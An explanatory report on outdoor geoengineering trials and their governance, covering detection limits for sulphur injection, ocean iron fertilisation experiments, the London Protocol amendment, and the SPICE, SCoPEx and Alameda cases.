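A rough calculation shows how far a small trial falls short. Suppose that the global average temperature varies naturally by about 0.1°C from year to year. If the years are independent, averaging over *n* of them reduces this noise to 0.1/√*n*. Reflective's *Methodology* for the database equates a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year with roughly 0.1°C of cooling. On that basis:

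- 10 tonnes a year would cool the planet by a millionth of a degree, and the noise would take ten billion years to shrink to the size of the signal.
- 25,000 tonnes a year would cool it by 0.0025°C, and the wait would be 1,600 years.
- A million tonnes a year would produce a signal as large as the noise in one year, and about three times as large after ten.

These figures are optimistic, because natural swings such as El Niño persist from one year to the next, greenhouse warming continues in the background, and the oceans delay the response. Rainfall in a single region also varies much more than the planet's average temperature.

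Volcanic eruptions provide a check on the calculation. The cooling after Pinatubo erupted in 1991 was unmistakable, and the Asian summer monsoon weakened sharply the following year. Kasatochi in Alaska released about 1.5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 2008, and Sarychev in Russia's Kuril Islands released about 2 million in 2009. Scientists could not distinguish any climate effect of either from ordinary variability. Each was a single pulse whose particles soon fell out, so a release of similar size repeated every year would be easier to detect. But all the proposed small trials would release far less material than either of these two eruptions.

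In model simulations, injecting 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, about one Pinatubo every four years, cools the planet but also reduces summer rain in Africa and Asia, which could affect food and water for more than 2 billion people. With a much smaller injection, any change in the monsoon would be too small to distinguish from natural variation. Injecting only in the Arctic would not limit the danger, because in simulations this cools the air as far south as 30°N, roughly the latitude of Cairo, and weakens the same monsoons. Testing whether the method harms the monsoon would therefore require running it for years at a scale that might do so.

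MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues argued in *Can we test geoengineering?* (2011) that the climate response could be tested without full-scale use. Using a climate model, they examined the trade-off between the strength of an intervention and its duration, and concluded that meaningful tests were possible within a decade. But such a test, which they call "sub-scale deployment", would be global and last for years. Their result implies that a large trial can differ more from full deployment than critics had claimed, though a small trial still could not test the climate response.

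The table sets out the steps. Apart from the Harvard plan, the quantities are Reflective's.

| Sulphur dioxide released (the Harvard plan used other particles) | What researchers could learn |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 kg of particles (Harvard balloon) | Mixing, clumping and chemistry over about a day |
| 10 to 100 tonnes | How droplets form and grow over days to weeks |
| 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes in a season | Growth within an existing haze, lifetime, spread by winds |
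| More than 1 million tonnes a year | The first discernible cooling, about 0.1°C |
| Enough for at least 0.5°C of cooling over at least 20 years | Effects that appear only with long use |

More can be learned locally about marine cloud brightening, because the salt stays near the ship and instruments can measure a cloud's brightness. Its trials would also have to grow. *Defining Scales of Field Studies and Experiments to Assess Marine Cloud Brightening* (Doherty, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) lays out a sequence of scales. A research digest, *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)* (2026), gives the areas as 10 to 100 square kilometres for local tests and 1,000 to 100,000 for regional ones, the largest being about the size of Iceland. How a brightened region affects rainfall far away remains a question about the whole climate system.

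### The UN Environment Programme's paper

In May 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published a working paper subtitled *Scientific evidence does not support SRM as a viable climate solution*. SRM, or solar radiation modification, is another name for reflecting sunlight. *Precaution Means Non-Use* (Wewerinke-Singh, Bruggink and colleagues, 2026), a reply from academics who want a non-use agreement, says the UNEP paper describes field experiments as "inherently limited in scope" and unable to resolve uncertainties about the global climate response.

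UNEP and Reflective hardly differ on the physics. On Reflective's scale, a discernible effect on surface climate takes over a million tonnes a year. They disagree more about what to do next, though UNEP is less opposed to research than its subtitle suggests. De Richter (2026), in *UNEP*, posted the summary of findings to a mailing list. The summary calls for a "limited scientific inquiry" under globally coordinated oversight and adds that precaution does not mean paralysis.

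In SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts*, several specialists complained about the report's subtitle. Kwesi Quagraine, a climate scientist at the University of Cape Coast in Ghana, pointed out that having too little evidence to justify deployment is different from having evidence that the method cannot work. He feared that if people confused the two, African researchers would lose their funding while work continued elsewhere. His distinction is fair, because uncertainty about the climate response is a strong reason not to deploy the method but very little evidence of whether it would work.

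Supporters of non-use criticize the paper from the opposite position. Writing for the Center for International Environmental Law, Church (2026) complains in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* that UNEP stresses the limits of small experiments but still calls for more research. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues say that the decisive risks are not gaps in knowledge. Measuring droplets would not settle who should control the planet's temperature or what people harmed by that control could claim.

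Reflective concedes part of this. Its database excludes social and political uncertainties. An early version included the physical effects of a sudden halt to the cooling, but Reflective notes that the likelihood and length of such a halt are social questions and far more uncertain than the physics. Even a perfect set of trials would therefore leave one of the main dangers almost as uncertain as before. That limits what trials can contribute to a decision on deployment, but a government weighing the political risks would still want to know whether half a degree of cooling takes 3 million or 7 million tonnes a year.

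### If useful trials have to grow

This weakens the most common defence of small trials, that they are too small to matter. A rule that exempted everything below POST's one-ton limit for small experiments would have let the Harvard balloon fly, but a 10-tonne flight of the kind Reflective proposes would need approval. Reflective's second experiment would be 25 times the upper limit of POST's intermediate range. *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments* surveys 14 plausible experiments and similarly finds that many fall in a middle zone where the scientific value is high and governance is underdeveloped.

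Exempting small trials therefore postpones the dispute, which would be harder to settle later. A team with good results from 10 tonnes would have a scientific reason to ask for 25,000, because the first release would have left the larger questions open. It could also argue that the larger release would not measurably affect the climate, since Reflective considers even 100,000 tonnes in a season too small for that. Smith thinks that experiments may grow larger and spread to more places, and he expects countries outside an experiment to want agreed limits on the amount and frequency of later releases.

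Postponement has some value. Reflective estimates that the 10-tonne experiment and the modelling work after it would take four to eight years. Governments could use that time to negotiate over a specific larger trial, with better information than they have now. It is doubtful that they would, given how little they have agreed so far. People who want rules first can reasonably ask whoever approves the first trial to state openly what the second is likely to be, so that nobody approves 10 tonnes believing the programme ends there.

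### Ending a line of research early

A better reply from supporters of trials is that a second trial may never be needed. Early results could show that a method does not work and spare everyone the cost and argument of another trial, much as disappointing iron experiments reduced interest in ocean fertilisation. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Gruener (2026), the chief executive of Reflective, writes that the organisation's roadmap "will have done its job" if research shows aerosol injection to be a bad idea. Antena 3's *Cum putem „umbri” Pământul ca să câștigăm timp în fața încălzirii globale* recounts that she and the climate scientist Daniele Visioni have also argued in the *Guardian* that research can expose failures early and make irresponsible proposals less likely to gain support.

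The potential saving is large. Reflective estimates that the whole programme, up to a decision on whether to begin cooling, would take 10 to 22 years and cost $370 million to $1.36 billion. By comparison, POST estimates that worldwide funding for all research on reflecting sunlight totalled about $340 million between 2007 and 2025.

Gruener says the programme should continue past each gate only if three conditions hold: projections have improved, at least one scenario looks likely to reduce climate risks, and the next phase would resolve something that still matters and could go ahead responsibly. Otherwise researchers would repeat the work or stop. The second condition is essential because Reflective's proposed tests for the gates mainly check whether its ratings of uncertainty have fallen, and a confident finding that the method is dangerous would lower uncertainty just as well as one that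 it is safe.

It is harder to say which result from a 10-tonne flight would end the programme. If the droplets grew larger than hoped, cooling would take more sulphur and cause more side effects, but researchers could try another altitude, substance or release method. Smith plans for this variation because the release method influences particle size. A disappointing flight could easily lead to more flights. Researchers can also find some early failures without going outdoors. The March digest describes simulations in which impurities in synthetic diamond dust, a proposed alternative to sulphate, cut its cooling efficiency by up to 25 per cent.

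The promise to stop early is more believable if someone other than the sponsor decides, before the aircraft takes off, what counts as failure. Gruener accepts that independent parties should agree on the final criteria and leaves the specifics to them. For the first flight, the criterion could be as simple as a droplet size above which nobody would ask for the 25,000 tonnes.

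## Did international rules work for trials at sea?

Ocean fertilisation comes closest to a test of agreeing on rules first, because governments wrote international rules for it while it was still experimental. Scientists first put iron into the open sea in 1993. Governments first agreed on rules for this in 2008, before any deployment but fifteen years after that first small trial. The case can therefore show how an agreement affects later trials, but not what happens when everyone waits for an agreement before running any trials.

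### The iron experiments, 1993 to 2004

Large parts of the ocean, including most of the Southern Ocean around Antarctica, are rich in nitrate and phosphate but have little plankton. In the late 1980s the American oceanographer John Martin argued that these waters lacked iron, which plankton need in tiny amounts and which reaches remote seas mainly as dust. Bottle experiments supported him, but they excluded most of the animals that eat plankton and could not reproduce the sinking that carries carbon into deep water.

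The method changed little from one cruise to the next. The crew dissolved iron sulphate in acidified seawater and pumped it into the ship's wake along with an inert tracer gas. They used the tracer and drifting buoys to track the treated patch, and compared the water inside it with the water outside. In the first experiment, near the Galápagos Islands in October 1993, researchers spread about 450 kg of iron over roughly 64 square kilometres. Plankton began to grow, but within days less dense water covered the patch. Researchers returned in 1995, added a similar amount of iron in three doses, and saw chlorophyll, the green pigment in plankton, rise more than twentyfold.

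About ten more experiments took place by 2004, in the Southern Ocean, the North Pacific and the Atlantic. They confirmed that iron limits plankton growth in the regions Martin had in mind, but were much less conclusive about how much carbon reached deep water. In most experiments, animals ate much of the bloom near the surface, or the ship had to leave before anyone could see where the carbon went. The best result came from a German-led team in 2004, which followed a bloom inside an ocean eddy for more than five weeks and later reported that at least half of it had sunk below 1,000 metres. Other teams measured little or no extra sinking. Later work on stored samples found that added iron can favour a type of plankton that makes a nerve toxin.

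Ocean Visions, a non-profit that promotes research on ocean-based climate measures, still called for more testing in February 2026. It agreed that major uncertainties remain about how well iron fertilisation works and how it affects the environment, but found strong evidence that plankton-based methods could contribute meaningfully to carbon removal.

### Two decisions in 2008

A company, rather than a scientific cruise, prompted the first rules. Redgwell (2025) recounts in *Technological Change and the Law of the Sea* that a US firm called Planktos planned a commercial fertilisation project off the Galápagos. It hoped to sell carbon credits, which let a buyer claim the carbon removed against its own emissions. Planktos ran out of money and suspended its plans early in 2008, before governments had adopted any decision, but two treaty bodies had already taken up the subject.

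At a conference in Bonn in May 2008, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to ensure that no ocean fertilisation took place until there was an adequate scientific basis to justify it, including an assessment of the risks, and a "global, transparent and effective" system of control. They exempted small scientific studies in coastal waters, provided that the effects were assessed beforehand and no carbon offsets were sold from the results.

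This came close to requiring prior agreement, and its exception was of little use to the scientists concerned. Coastal water usually gets enough iron from rivers and sediment, so adding more teaches researchers little about the remote seas where iron is scarce. Experts advising UNESCO's oceanographic commission objected within weeks that the coastal limit was arbitrary and counterproductive.

In October the parties to the London Convention and London Protocol, the treaties on dumping at sea, agreed by consensus that ocean fertilisation fell within their treaties and that governments should allow it only as legitimate scientific research. They set no coastal limit, so a ship could in principle go to the middle of the Southern Ocean if the responsible national authority had assessed and approved the project. Within five months, governments had adopted two texts, neither legally binding, that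 differed on whether the same cruise should be allowed.

In 2010, the London parties adopted the Assessment Framework for Scientific Research Involving Ocean Fertilization. Under it, a national authority first decides whether a proposal is genuine research, then examines its environmental risks and monitoring plans. Redgwell notes that the framework applies to projects of any size, although small ones require less information. Parson and Keith proposed lighter requirements for the smallest solar experiments, mainly advance registration, open results and compliance with existing rules.

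### LOHAFEX: a halt of about two weeks

The gap between the two decisions mattered almost at once. On 7 January 2009 a joint team from Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute and India's National Institute of Oceanography left Cape Town on the German research ship *Polarstern*, bound for the South Atlantic sector of the Southern Ocean. For their experiment, LOHAFEX (*loha* is Hindi for iron), they planned to spread up to 20 tonnes of iron sulphate, about a fifth of it iron by weight, over some 300 square kilometres inside an eddy.

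Campaigners called this a breach of the Bonn decision because the site was far from any coast and no global system of control existed. The German environment ministry agreed. It had particular reason to care, because Germany had hosted the conference and its environment minister had chaired it. The German research ministry, which was funding the work, ordered the team not to release any iron until independent experts had reviewed the plan. The ship sailed on to the site and waited.

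The scientists could cite the London resolution, which allowed legitimate research in the open sea, and earlier experiments that had done no detectable lasting harm. The reviewers expected no significant environmental damage, and on 26 January the research ministry let the experiment proceed. No court or treaty body ruled on which of the two texts should prevail, or on whether 300 square kilometres counted as "small". Both texts were requests to governments, so Germany could go ahead without violating a binding obligation under either.

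The plankton roughly doubled in about two weeks and then stopped increasing, as small crustaceans ate the new growth. The water held very little silicate, which diatoms need for their glassy shells. Diatoms had produced the largest blooms in earlier experiments, and their heavy shells had helped carbon sink. Without them, very little extra carbon left the surface. After following the patch for 39 days, the team learned that iron alone would not store much carbon across a large part of the Southern Ocean. This negative result was useful, and it weakened the commercial case that had alarmed governments.

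LOHAFEX is a mildly encouraging test of the rules. A review delayed a sound experiment by about two weeks but did not prevent it. However, the review was improvised while an expensive ship was already at sea, because the assessment framework did not yet exist. The research ministry also backed the experiment and let it proceed, although the environment ministry considered it a breach of the Bonn decision. A university team without such backing might have lost its place on the ship.

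### The Haida project: nobody asked

In July 2012 a fishing vessel spread about 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust over roughly 10,000 square kilometres of the Pacific west of British Columbia, over thirty times the area of LOHAFEX. A Haida village had paid for the project, hoping to revive its salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. Russ George, who had led Planktos, helped to run it. The public did not hear of it until the *Guardian* reported it in October.

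Parson and Keith wrote that the project had apparently gone ahead without the Canadian authorities' knowledge, yet had violated no international law. They also complained that it lacked adequate measurements and controls. A large bloom did appear, but eddies in that region also produce blooms naturally, and salmon numbers vary greatly for many reasons, so nobody could tell what the iron had achieved without a proper comparison.

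Their legal reading is plausible, but it does not mean the project was lawful. Treaties bind states, so a village or company cannot usually break one. The question in international law was whether Canada had done enough to prevent the release, and the 2008 and 2010 texts only advised Canada on how to do this. Canadian law, however, requires a permit for disposal at sea, and the environment ministry opened an investigation. The London parties expressed grave concern when they met that November.

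This is the clearest failure of the rules among the projects at sea. The London texts were meant to separate legitimate research from commercial ventures, and this venture had weak science, an interest in carbon credits and no approval. It also shows a limit that a stronger treaty would share, because even a binding rule works through a national authority, which has to know about a project before it can refuse a permit.

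### How the 2013 amendment works

A year later, on 18 October 2013, the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment that would turn the research-only rule into binding law. A government applying it to a proposed trial would go through these steps:

1. It asks whether the project would place matter in the sea for a purpose listed in a new annex 4. The list so far contains only ocean fertilisation, defined by the main intention of stimulating plankton growth. Conventional fish farming is excluded. The Haida project would have been covered whether its sponsors wanted salmon or carbon credits.
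2. If the activity is listed, the government must forbid it unless the list provides an exception. For ocean fertilisation the only exception is legitimate scientific research.
3. It tests that claim against annex 5. The work should answer a question that adds to scientific knowledge, use suitable methods, undergo peer review and lead to published results. Economic interests must not influence the design or outcome, and nobody should make money directly from the experiment.
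4. It assesses the likely effects on the site and on marine life, and how the team would monitor and limit them.
5. If the project passes, the government issues a permit with conditions on monitoring, reporting and what to do if something goes wrong. Otherwise it refuses.

A single national government issues the permit, without a vote of the parties. Other countries help write the test but cannot veto individual trials.

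Accounts differ on whether the amendment bans methods that are not listed in annex 4. The IMO, which hosts the two treaties, describes it as a ban on all marine geoengineering except what annex 4 allows, and Redgwell also reads it as permitting research only on listed methods. But the new article 6bis forbids only activities "listed in annex 4". On that wording, the amendment would not cover adding lime to the sea until the parties listed it, though the Protocol's general rules on placing matter in the sea could still apply.

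Germany shows how the stricter approach can block research. Its national law prohibits every kind of marine geoengineering except fertilisation research, according to *Feeder Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for OSPAR, the treaty body that protects the north-east Atlantic. The government is now revising the law so that scientists can study other methods too. Until it does, German researchers may apply to test fertilisation, the method that caused the original alarm, but not methods such as alkalinity enhancement in German waters. Governments had hardly considered alkalinity enhancement in 2013, and its trials are now blocked by a list written for fertilisation.

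### Nine acceptances out of 37

The amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of the Protocol's parties accept it, and it would then bind only the countries that had accepted it. The United Kingdom was the first to do so, in June 2016 (MarineLink, *UK First to Accept Marine Geoengineering Amendments*, 2016). By the parties' meeting in autumn 2025, nine countries had accepted it: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK. The requirement is 37 of 55 parties, according to Dixon, who attended the meeting as an observer (*London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*, 2025). The number of acceptances was still nine in OSPAR's 2026 report.

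Three of the nine had joined in the preceding year. At that pace, which is much faster than the average since 2013, the amendment would take effect in about 2035.

Part of the delay comes from the treaty's amendment procedure, which is slow whatever the subject. In 2009 the parties agreed to another amendment, allowing exports of carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed. Several governments actively wanted this, yet Dixon counts only 15 acceptances in sixteen years. To get round the delay, the parties agreed in 2019 to let willing countries apply that amendment provisionally, and twelve have signed up to do so. The parties have not yet done the same for the geoengineering amendment.

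In 2022 the parties chose four more approaches for priority review: alkalinity enhancement, growing or sinking seaweed and other biomass, reflective particles or bubbles on the sea surface, and marine cloud brightening. They have disagreed about whether they can add methods to an amendment that is not yet in force, or whether a non-binding resolution would be better. Cloud brightening is meant to put salt into the air, and Redgwell reports that the parties do not agree on whether their treaties cover it at all.

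The 2025 meeting produced mostly a work plan. According to IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, the parties would seek more acceptances, refine definitions and clarify how to apply the draft assessment frameworks. They would also try to agree on how to interpret annex 5's rule on money. A strict reading of that rule would bar any trial whose operator sells carbon credits from it. This could exclude many of the companies now working at sea, because they depend on such sales.

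The parties achieved more at their meeting of 5 to 9 October 2026, when they adopted frameworks for assessing research on ocean fertilisation, alkalinity enhancement and the sinking of biomass. PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026) lists what a proposal must contain, including a legitimate scientific purpose, a risk assessment, consultation, peer review, monitoring and open reporting. Governments will decide case by case and can reopen an assessment when new information emerges. The parties also said that further research must come before anyone considers activities beyond the research stage. La Prensa's *OMI establece nuevas reglas para evaluar proyectos de geoingeniería marina y proteger* (2026) describes the frameworks as guidance and stresses that they give no general permission for commercial projects.

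The frameworks let governments cover new methods without first settling the dispute over the amendment. But they do not change the amendment's legal status, so a government that ignores the guidance faces no new legal consequence. The 2025 work plan included a fourth draft, on making the sea surface more reflective, but the parties adopted only the other three.

### An alkalinity trial under a national permit

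The most carefully documented recent trial at sea took place before any of these frameworks for alkalinity existed. In August 2025, the LOC-NESS project, led by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, released sodium hydroxide (lye), a strong alkali, into the Gulf of Maine. Centrum.cz's *Vědci vlili 62 500 litrů louhu do Atlantiku a pět dní sledovali* reports that the team released about 62,500 litres of 50 per cent solution about 61 km from Cape Cod, while Infobae's *Un experimento tiñó de rojo el mar* (2026) reports 65,000 litres and 80 km. The crew added a red dye to track the patch.

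The team needed a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under US ocean dumping law. The EPA accepted the complete application in May 2024 and received over 250 public comments in two rounds. It also consulted the federal wildlife and fisheries agencies about endangered species. It issued the permit in April 2025, about eleven months after accepting the application.

The researchers used some of that time to improve the trial. They cut the planned amount of alkali to about a quarter after further laboratory tests showed that the smaller dose would be enough to answer the main questions. They also dropped a planned stage near Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts. Centrum.cz does not say how much of this they would have done anyway, so the permit process may be only partly responsible for the improvements.

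The release took six hours. The permit capped the water's pH at 8.7 (higher numbers mean more alkaline). When sensors on board showed a value slightly above this, the crew cut the flow by about half. Sarah Schumann, a fisheries observer, witnessed this. The episode was small, but a limit written in advance changed what the crew did during the trial, and none of the international texts on fertilisation had that effect in the Haida case.

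The team presented its first results in February 2026, before peer review. The patch spread much as models had predicted, and researchers could track it for about five days. They found no significant differences between the patch and the surrounding water in bacteria, plankton numbers or signs of plankton health. Infobae reports that they also saw no relevant harm to the larvae of fish or crustaceans, but did not examine adult fish or marine mammals.

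Results on carbon are less settled. Infobae reports an early estimate that the water took up as much as 10 tonnes of carbon during the trial. The team's most favourable estimate is that the water would absorb about 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a year, roughly the annual emissions of five people in Britain. The solution held close to 48 tonnes of sodium hydroxide, and if every molecule led to the uptake of one molecule of carbon dioxide, the total would be about 52 tonnes. The ratio in seawater is usually somewhat lower, so 50 tonnes is near the ceiling. As of September 2026, the team had not yet published a measured amount, according to Centrum.cz.

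The United States belongs to the London Convention but not to the newer Protocol, so the 2013 amendment would not have bound it even if it had been in force. In practice, a national agency, the EPA, governed LOC-NESS and had the power to refuse it. That worked for a publicly accountable research team with no commercial stake in the trial. Schumann reported a worry among fishers that the trial could serve as a "Trojan horse" for people who want to sell carbon credits. The EPA's review of one release could not settle that worry, because the worry was about what others might do later.

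### What the High Seas Treaty adds

The High Seas Treaty, an agreement to protect marine life in international waters, took effect on 17 January 2026. Environmental impact assessment is one of its four main subjects (International Institute for Sustainable Development [IISD], 2025). The treaty already binds far more countries than have accepted the London amendment. It applied to 81 countries at the start, but the United States had not ratified it (dpa-AFX, *International Marine Protection Treaty Comes Into Force*, 2026). By the time the UK ratified it in July, more than 90 other countries had joined (Speare-Cole, *UK ratifies landmark UN ocean protection treaty*).

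For trials at sea, the ocean treaty's main contribution is a binding duty to assess projects and consult other governments about them. Lo (2025), in *Deep-sea geoengineering set for scrutiny, as ocean treaty approval nears*, explains that governments must assess activities on the high seas that may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the marine environment. They must also notify and consult other governments. The government responsible for the project still decides whether it goes ahead, so other countries can object but cannot veto it.

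A small trial might need only part of this process. Under the treaty, a government first screens an activity that may have more than a "minor or transitory" effect, then carries out a full assessment if the screening gives reason to expect serious harm. A 300-square-kilometre bloom that fades within weeks might or might not need screening. An assessment already done under another treaty can also count, which is one reason the London parties agreed in October to keep working on how the two sets of rules fit together.

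Location also matters, because the treaty's assessment rules are aimed at waters beyond national jurisdiction, which generally begin about 370 km from land. The rules would have covered LOHAFEX but not LOC-NESS. Many newer projects are much closer to shore. According to OSPAR, a company called SeaGen has a 49-year lease on 500 square kilometres of Antigua's waters to test robots that sink seaweed. Under the law of the sea, the coastal state largely decides whether to allow trials in such waters.

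### Why the iron experiments stopped

No team has run an iron fertilisation experiment on the scale of LOHAFEX, with comparable scientific measurements, since 2009. The 2008 rules, which opponents of prior agreement sometimes blame, are probably not the main reason, because the decline started earlier. Researchers ran about a dozen experiments between 1993 and 2004, then none until LOHAFEX, and for most of that gap governments had no specific rules on fertilisation.

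The number of experiments would probably have fallen even if no treaty body had discussed the subject, for simpler scientific and financial reasons. By 2004 researchers had answered Martin's question, and repeating the same kind of trial would have added little. To learn more about carbon storage, they needed larger patches and longer cruises, and ship time is expensive. LOHAFEX then produced a discouraging result for funders.

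The rules may still have discouraged some scientists. After watching ministers argue over a ship already at sea, a funder could reasonably prefer a project without that risk. A researcher who expects years of controversy may never write a proposal, and treaty records would not show this. Measuring the effect would require asking researchers and funding agencies what they considered and dropped after 2008, and comparing their answers with the plans they had before.

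The growth of other ocean methods gives a partial comparison. OSPAR cites a German study that found more than fifty start-ups in marine carbon removal by 2025, about twice as many as in 2020, with interest moving from fertilisation towards alkalinity and seaweed. Field trials also became more common in those years, although the London parties declared in 2023 that everything except legitimate research should be deferred. A general statement of concern evidently does not stop trials when investors are willing to pay for them. But companies moved towards methods that the binding amendment would not yet cover. The specific rules on fertilisation may have contributed to this shift, or alkalinity may simply have looked like a better way to store carbon.

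Local objections have sometimes been more effective than treaties. In Cornwall, the company Planetary Technologies ran an alkalinity trial through the local wastewater system. After residents raised concerns, it withdrew its proposal for a follow-up until the regulator had more information. The 2013 amendment, which the UK had accepted years before, did not cover alkalinity.

On this evidence, the rules delayed good trials less than their critics feared. LOHAFEX lost about two weeks to a dispute that clearer rules might have avoided, and the eleven months LOC-NESS spent on its permit were due to national law. Germany's ban on research into newer methods is a more serious problem, and it arose because Germany turned a narrow international list into a broad national prohibition. The rules also achieved less than their supporters hoped, since they did not stop the Haida project and have not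 kept companies from selling carbon credits for still-unproven methods.

The rules' most likely success is that iron fertilisation never became a business. From 2008 governments said that it was acceptable only as research and that nobody should sell offsets from it, which made it hard for firms to offer buyers credible credits. Disappointing scientific results also discouraged commercial projects, and Planktos had already failed by then. Still, a rule against selling offsets has an advantage over a rule against trials, because it removes much of the incentive for projects like the Haida one while still allowing research like LOHAFEX.

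## What happened to climate trials in the air without international rules?

Governments have never written rules for trials in the air comparable to the London texts on ocean fertilisation, and people still disagree about whether the 2010 biodiversity decision covers a small balloon flight. Researchers, universities and funders have therefore overseen trials themselves. Under these arrangements, a British team abandoned a trial using a hose, a Harvard team abandoned one using a balloon, and a Californian city stopped a trial of a salt sprayer after about 20 minutes of use. Expert reviews found little physical risk in any of the three trials.

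### SPICE: a funder's gate and a patent

SPICE was a £1.6 million British project, led by Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, that studied delivering particles to the stratosphere through a 20 km pipe hanging from a balloon. Its outdoor test would have been far smaller. The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project* describes a tethered balloon at 1 km and a pump sending up 100 kg of water an hour, less than an ordinary garden hose delivers. The engineers wanted to see how wind moved the balloon so they could use computer models to predict how a full-size one would behave at 20 km.

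The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public body that paid for most of SPICE, required a review, called a stage gate, before the test could go ahead. An independent panel would advise on whether the team had met five conditions: the test was safe, it complied with regulations, the team had explained clearly what the project was for, it had described possible future uses and would keep them under review, and it had a way of finding out what the public and interested groups thought. In June 2011 the panel was satisfied with the first two but wanted more work on the other three. EPSRC postponed the test that September.

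The gate therefore delayed a harmless test because of questions about what it might lead to, the same questions critics were asking. *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* similarly describes the SPICE test as a symbolic step towards outdoor experiments, even though it would have had no direct effect on the climate.

But the postponement had no end date, and EPSRC still had not approved the test by May 2012, when the team cancelled it. Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the project, complained in Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* that the council had taken a very long time and that the team had had enough of waiting.

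The other problem was a patent application. Hunt, a Cambridge colleague and a consultant named Peter Davidson had filed it before anyone proposed SPICE, and it covered the kind of apparatus the project would use. Nobody accused them of wrongdoing, but some team members thought opponents would say that people stood to profit. None of EPSRC's five conditions concerned financial interests, so the team could have passed the gate without solving this problem. Watson blamed governance, intellectual property and public engagement, and it is hard to tell whether any one of them would have been enough on its own.

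*Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* rejects the usual view that SPICE was a governance failure and treats it as a social experiment that revealed what was at stake in such research. That reading is generous to a team whose field test was cancelled, but later overseers did cover the gap. The committee Harvard set up seven years afterwards reviewed the finances of the university's own project, among other things.

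### SCoPEx: a committee that came late

*Stratospheric controlled perturbation experiment*, the 2014 proposal for Harvard's SCoPEx balloon project, committed the team to a "fully independent risk assessment and approval process". Harvard did not appoint an outside committee until 2019. The committee could advise the university's vice provost for research on whether the experiment should go ahead and on what conditions, but it could not approve or forbid it.

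Its members had no model to copy. Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for part of its life, recalls in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that they began with a blank piece of paper. After several months the SCoPEx Advisory Committee published its proposed mission and review process and asked for comments. As Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* sets out, the process had five parts:

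- a review of engineering safety,
- a review of finances, including conflicts of interest,
- a legal review,
- a review of scientific merit, and
- a review of how the team involved the public.

The committee spent much of its time on public involvement. It adopted four principles, according to UC Santa Cruz (2024), the university of its co-chair Sikina Jinnah. Researchers should start involving the public as early as possible, and include social scientists with relevant experience while they are still designing the experiment. They should not presume to know what communities will worry about, and should plan how to respond to whatever people raise. The committee's final report also recommended ways to use those responses when deciding whether to approve a project.

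Sami leaders and environmental groups objected to the SCoPEx team's planned 2021 equipment flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, partly because nobody had consulted them. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that the Sami said releasing chalk dust would violate their philosophy towards the Earth and would do nothing about the root causes of climate change. The planned flight would not have released any dust, but these objections were to the project it would serve.

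Accounts differ on who called off the flight. Scientific American reports that the team suspended its plans, while SRM360's *SCoPEx* attributes the decision to the Swedish government. Most likely, each describes part of what happened. The advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which would have launched the balloon, withdrew.

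The consultation never took place. Shaw and Stock write in *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard's official statement, that the researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work. When Frank Keutsch formally ended the project in March 2024, he said it was time to focus on other research, and Harvard expected to reuse the balloon equipment for studies unrelated to geoengineering. The committee therefore neither vetoed nor approved SCoPEx. Jinnah and some other members would have wanted more work on public involvement before recommending that it proceed.

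### The case for a standing body

Ten members of the committee published their recommendations in *Science*, in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024). They recommend oversight that is standardised, centralised or both, and that exists before a team needs it. They think this would reduce the tensions they encountered. According to UC Santa Cruz's account, the article's main lesson is that designing oversight separately for each experiment doesn't work well enough.

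Members of the SCoPEx committee recall that it was formed several years into the project, too late to influence the early choices. Bedsworth says that it looked like an afterthought, and that some critics accused Harvard of creating it to justify the project. A body that already reviewed every team's proposals would be harder to dismiss. The committee and the researchers also struggled over who should run the public consultation, which a shared procedure could settle in advance.

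The experiment's location also caused trouble. *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance* (Talati, 2024), written by the other co-chair, notes that Harvard had intended the committee for an experiment within the United States. A committee designed for a domestic experiment may have the wrong members and contacts once the experiment moves abroad.

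Talati calls the SCoPEx committee a governance experiment in its own right and thinks later projects can build on its procedures, even though they were never fully used. She rejects the view that SCoPEx proved oversight of small experiments unworkable. In Mongabay's *Geoengineering gains momentum but governance is lacking critics say* (2024), she said the "biggest problem" was the lack of coordinated structures for approving small field experiments.

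The call for a standing body is a call for rules before trials, but not necessarily for prior agreement between governments, because a national agency or a group of funders could run one. Such a body would probably have solved the problems of timing and suspicion at Harvard, but it might not have satisfied the Sami, who opposed the method itself. It would still have to decide whether such opposition is a reason to refuse a trial.

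### Alameda: who knew, and when

The University of Washington team's sprayer resembled a snow-maker and blew a mist of salt water across the flight deck of the USS Hornet, which is now a museum. According to Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*, the team sprayed on six days between 26 March and 5 April 2024, for less than three minutes at a time. The team had hoped to continue for months in different weather.

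Scientific American's *Geoengineering Test Quietly Launches Salt Crystals into Atmosphere* reports that the team filed a weather modification form with federal regulators. The team also had an expert assessment, which found the spray fell below the thresholds for further state and local environmental permits. In Alameda Post's *City Halts Climate Experiment*, the museum's director said she had believed the ship's lease and existing permits covered the work. Talati, who criticised the secrecy, accepted that the test met all current regulatory requirements.

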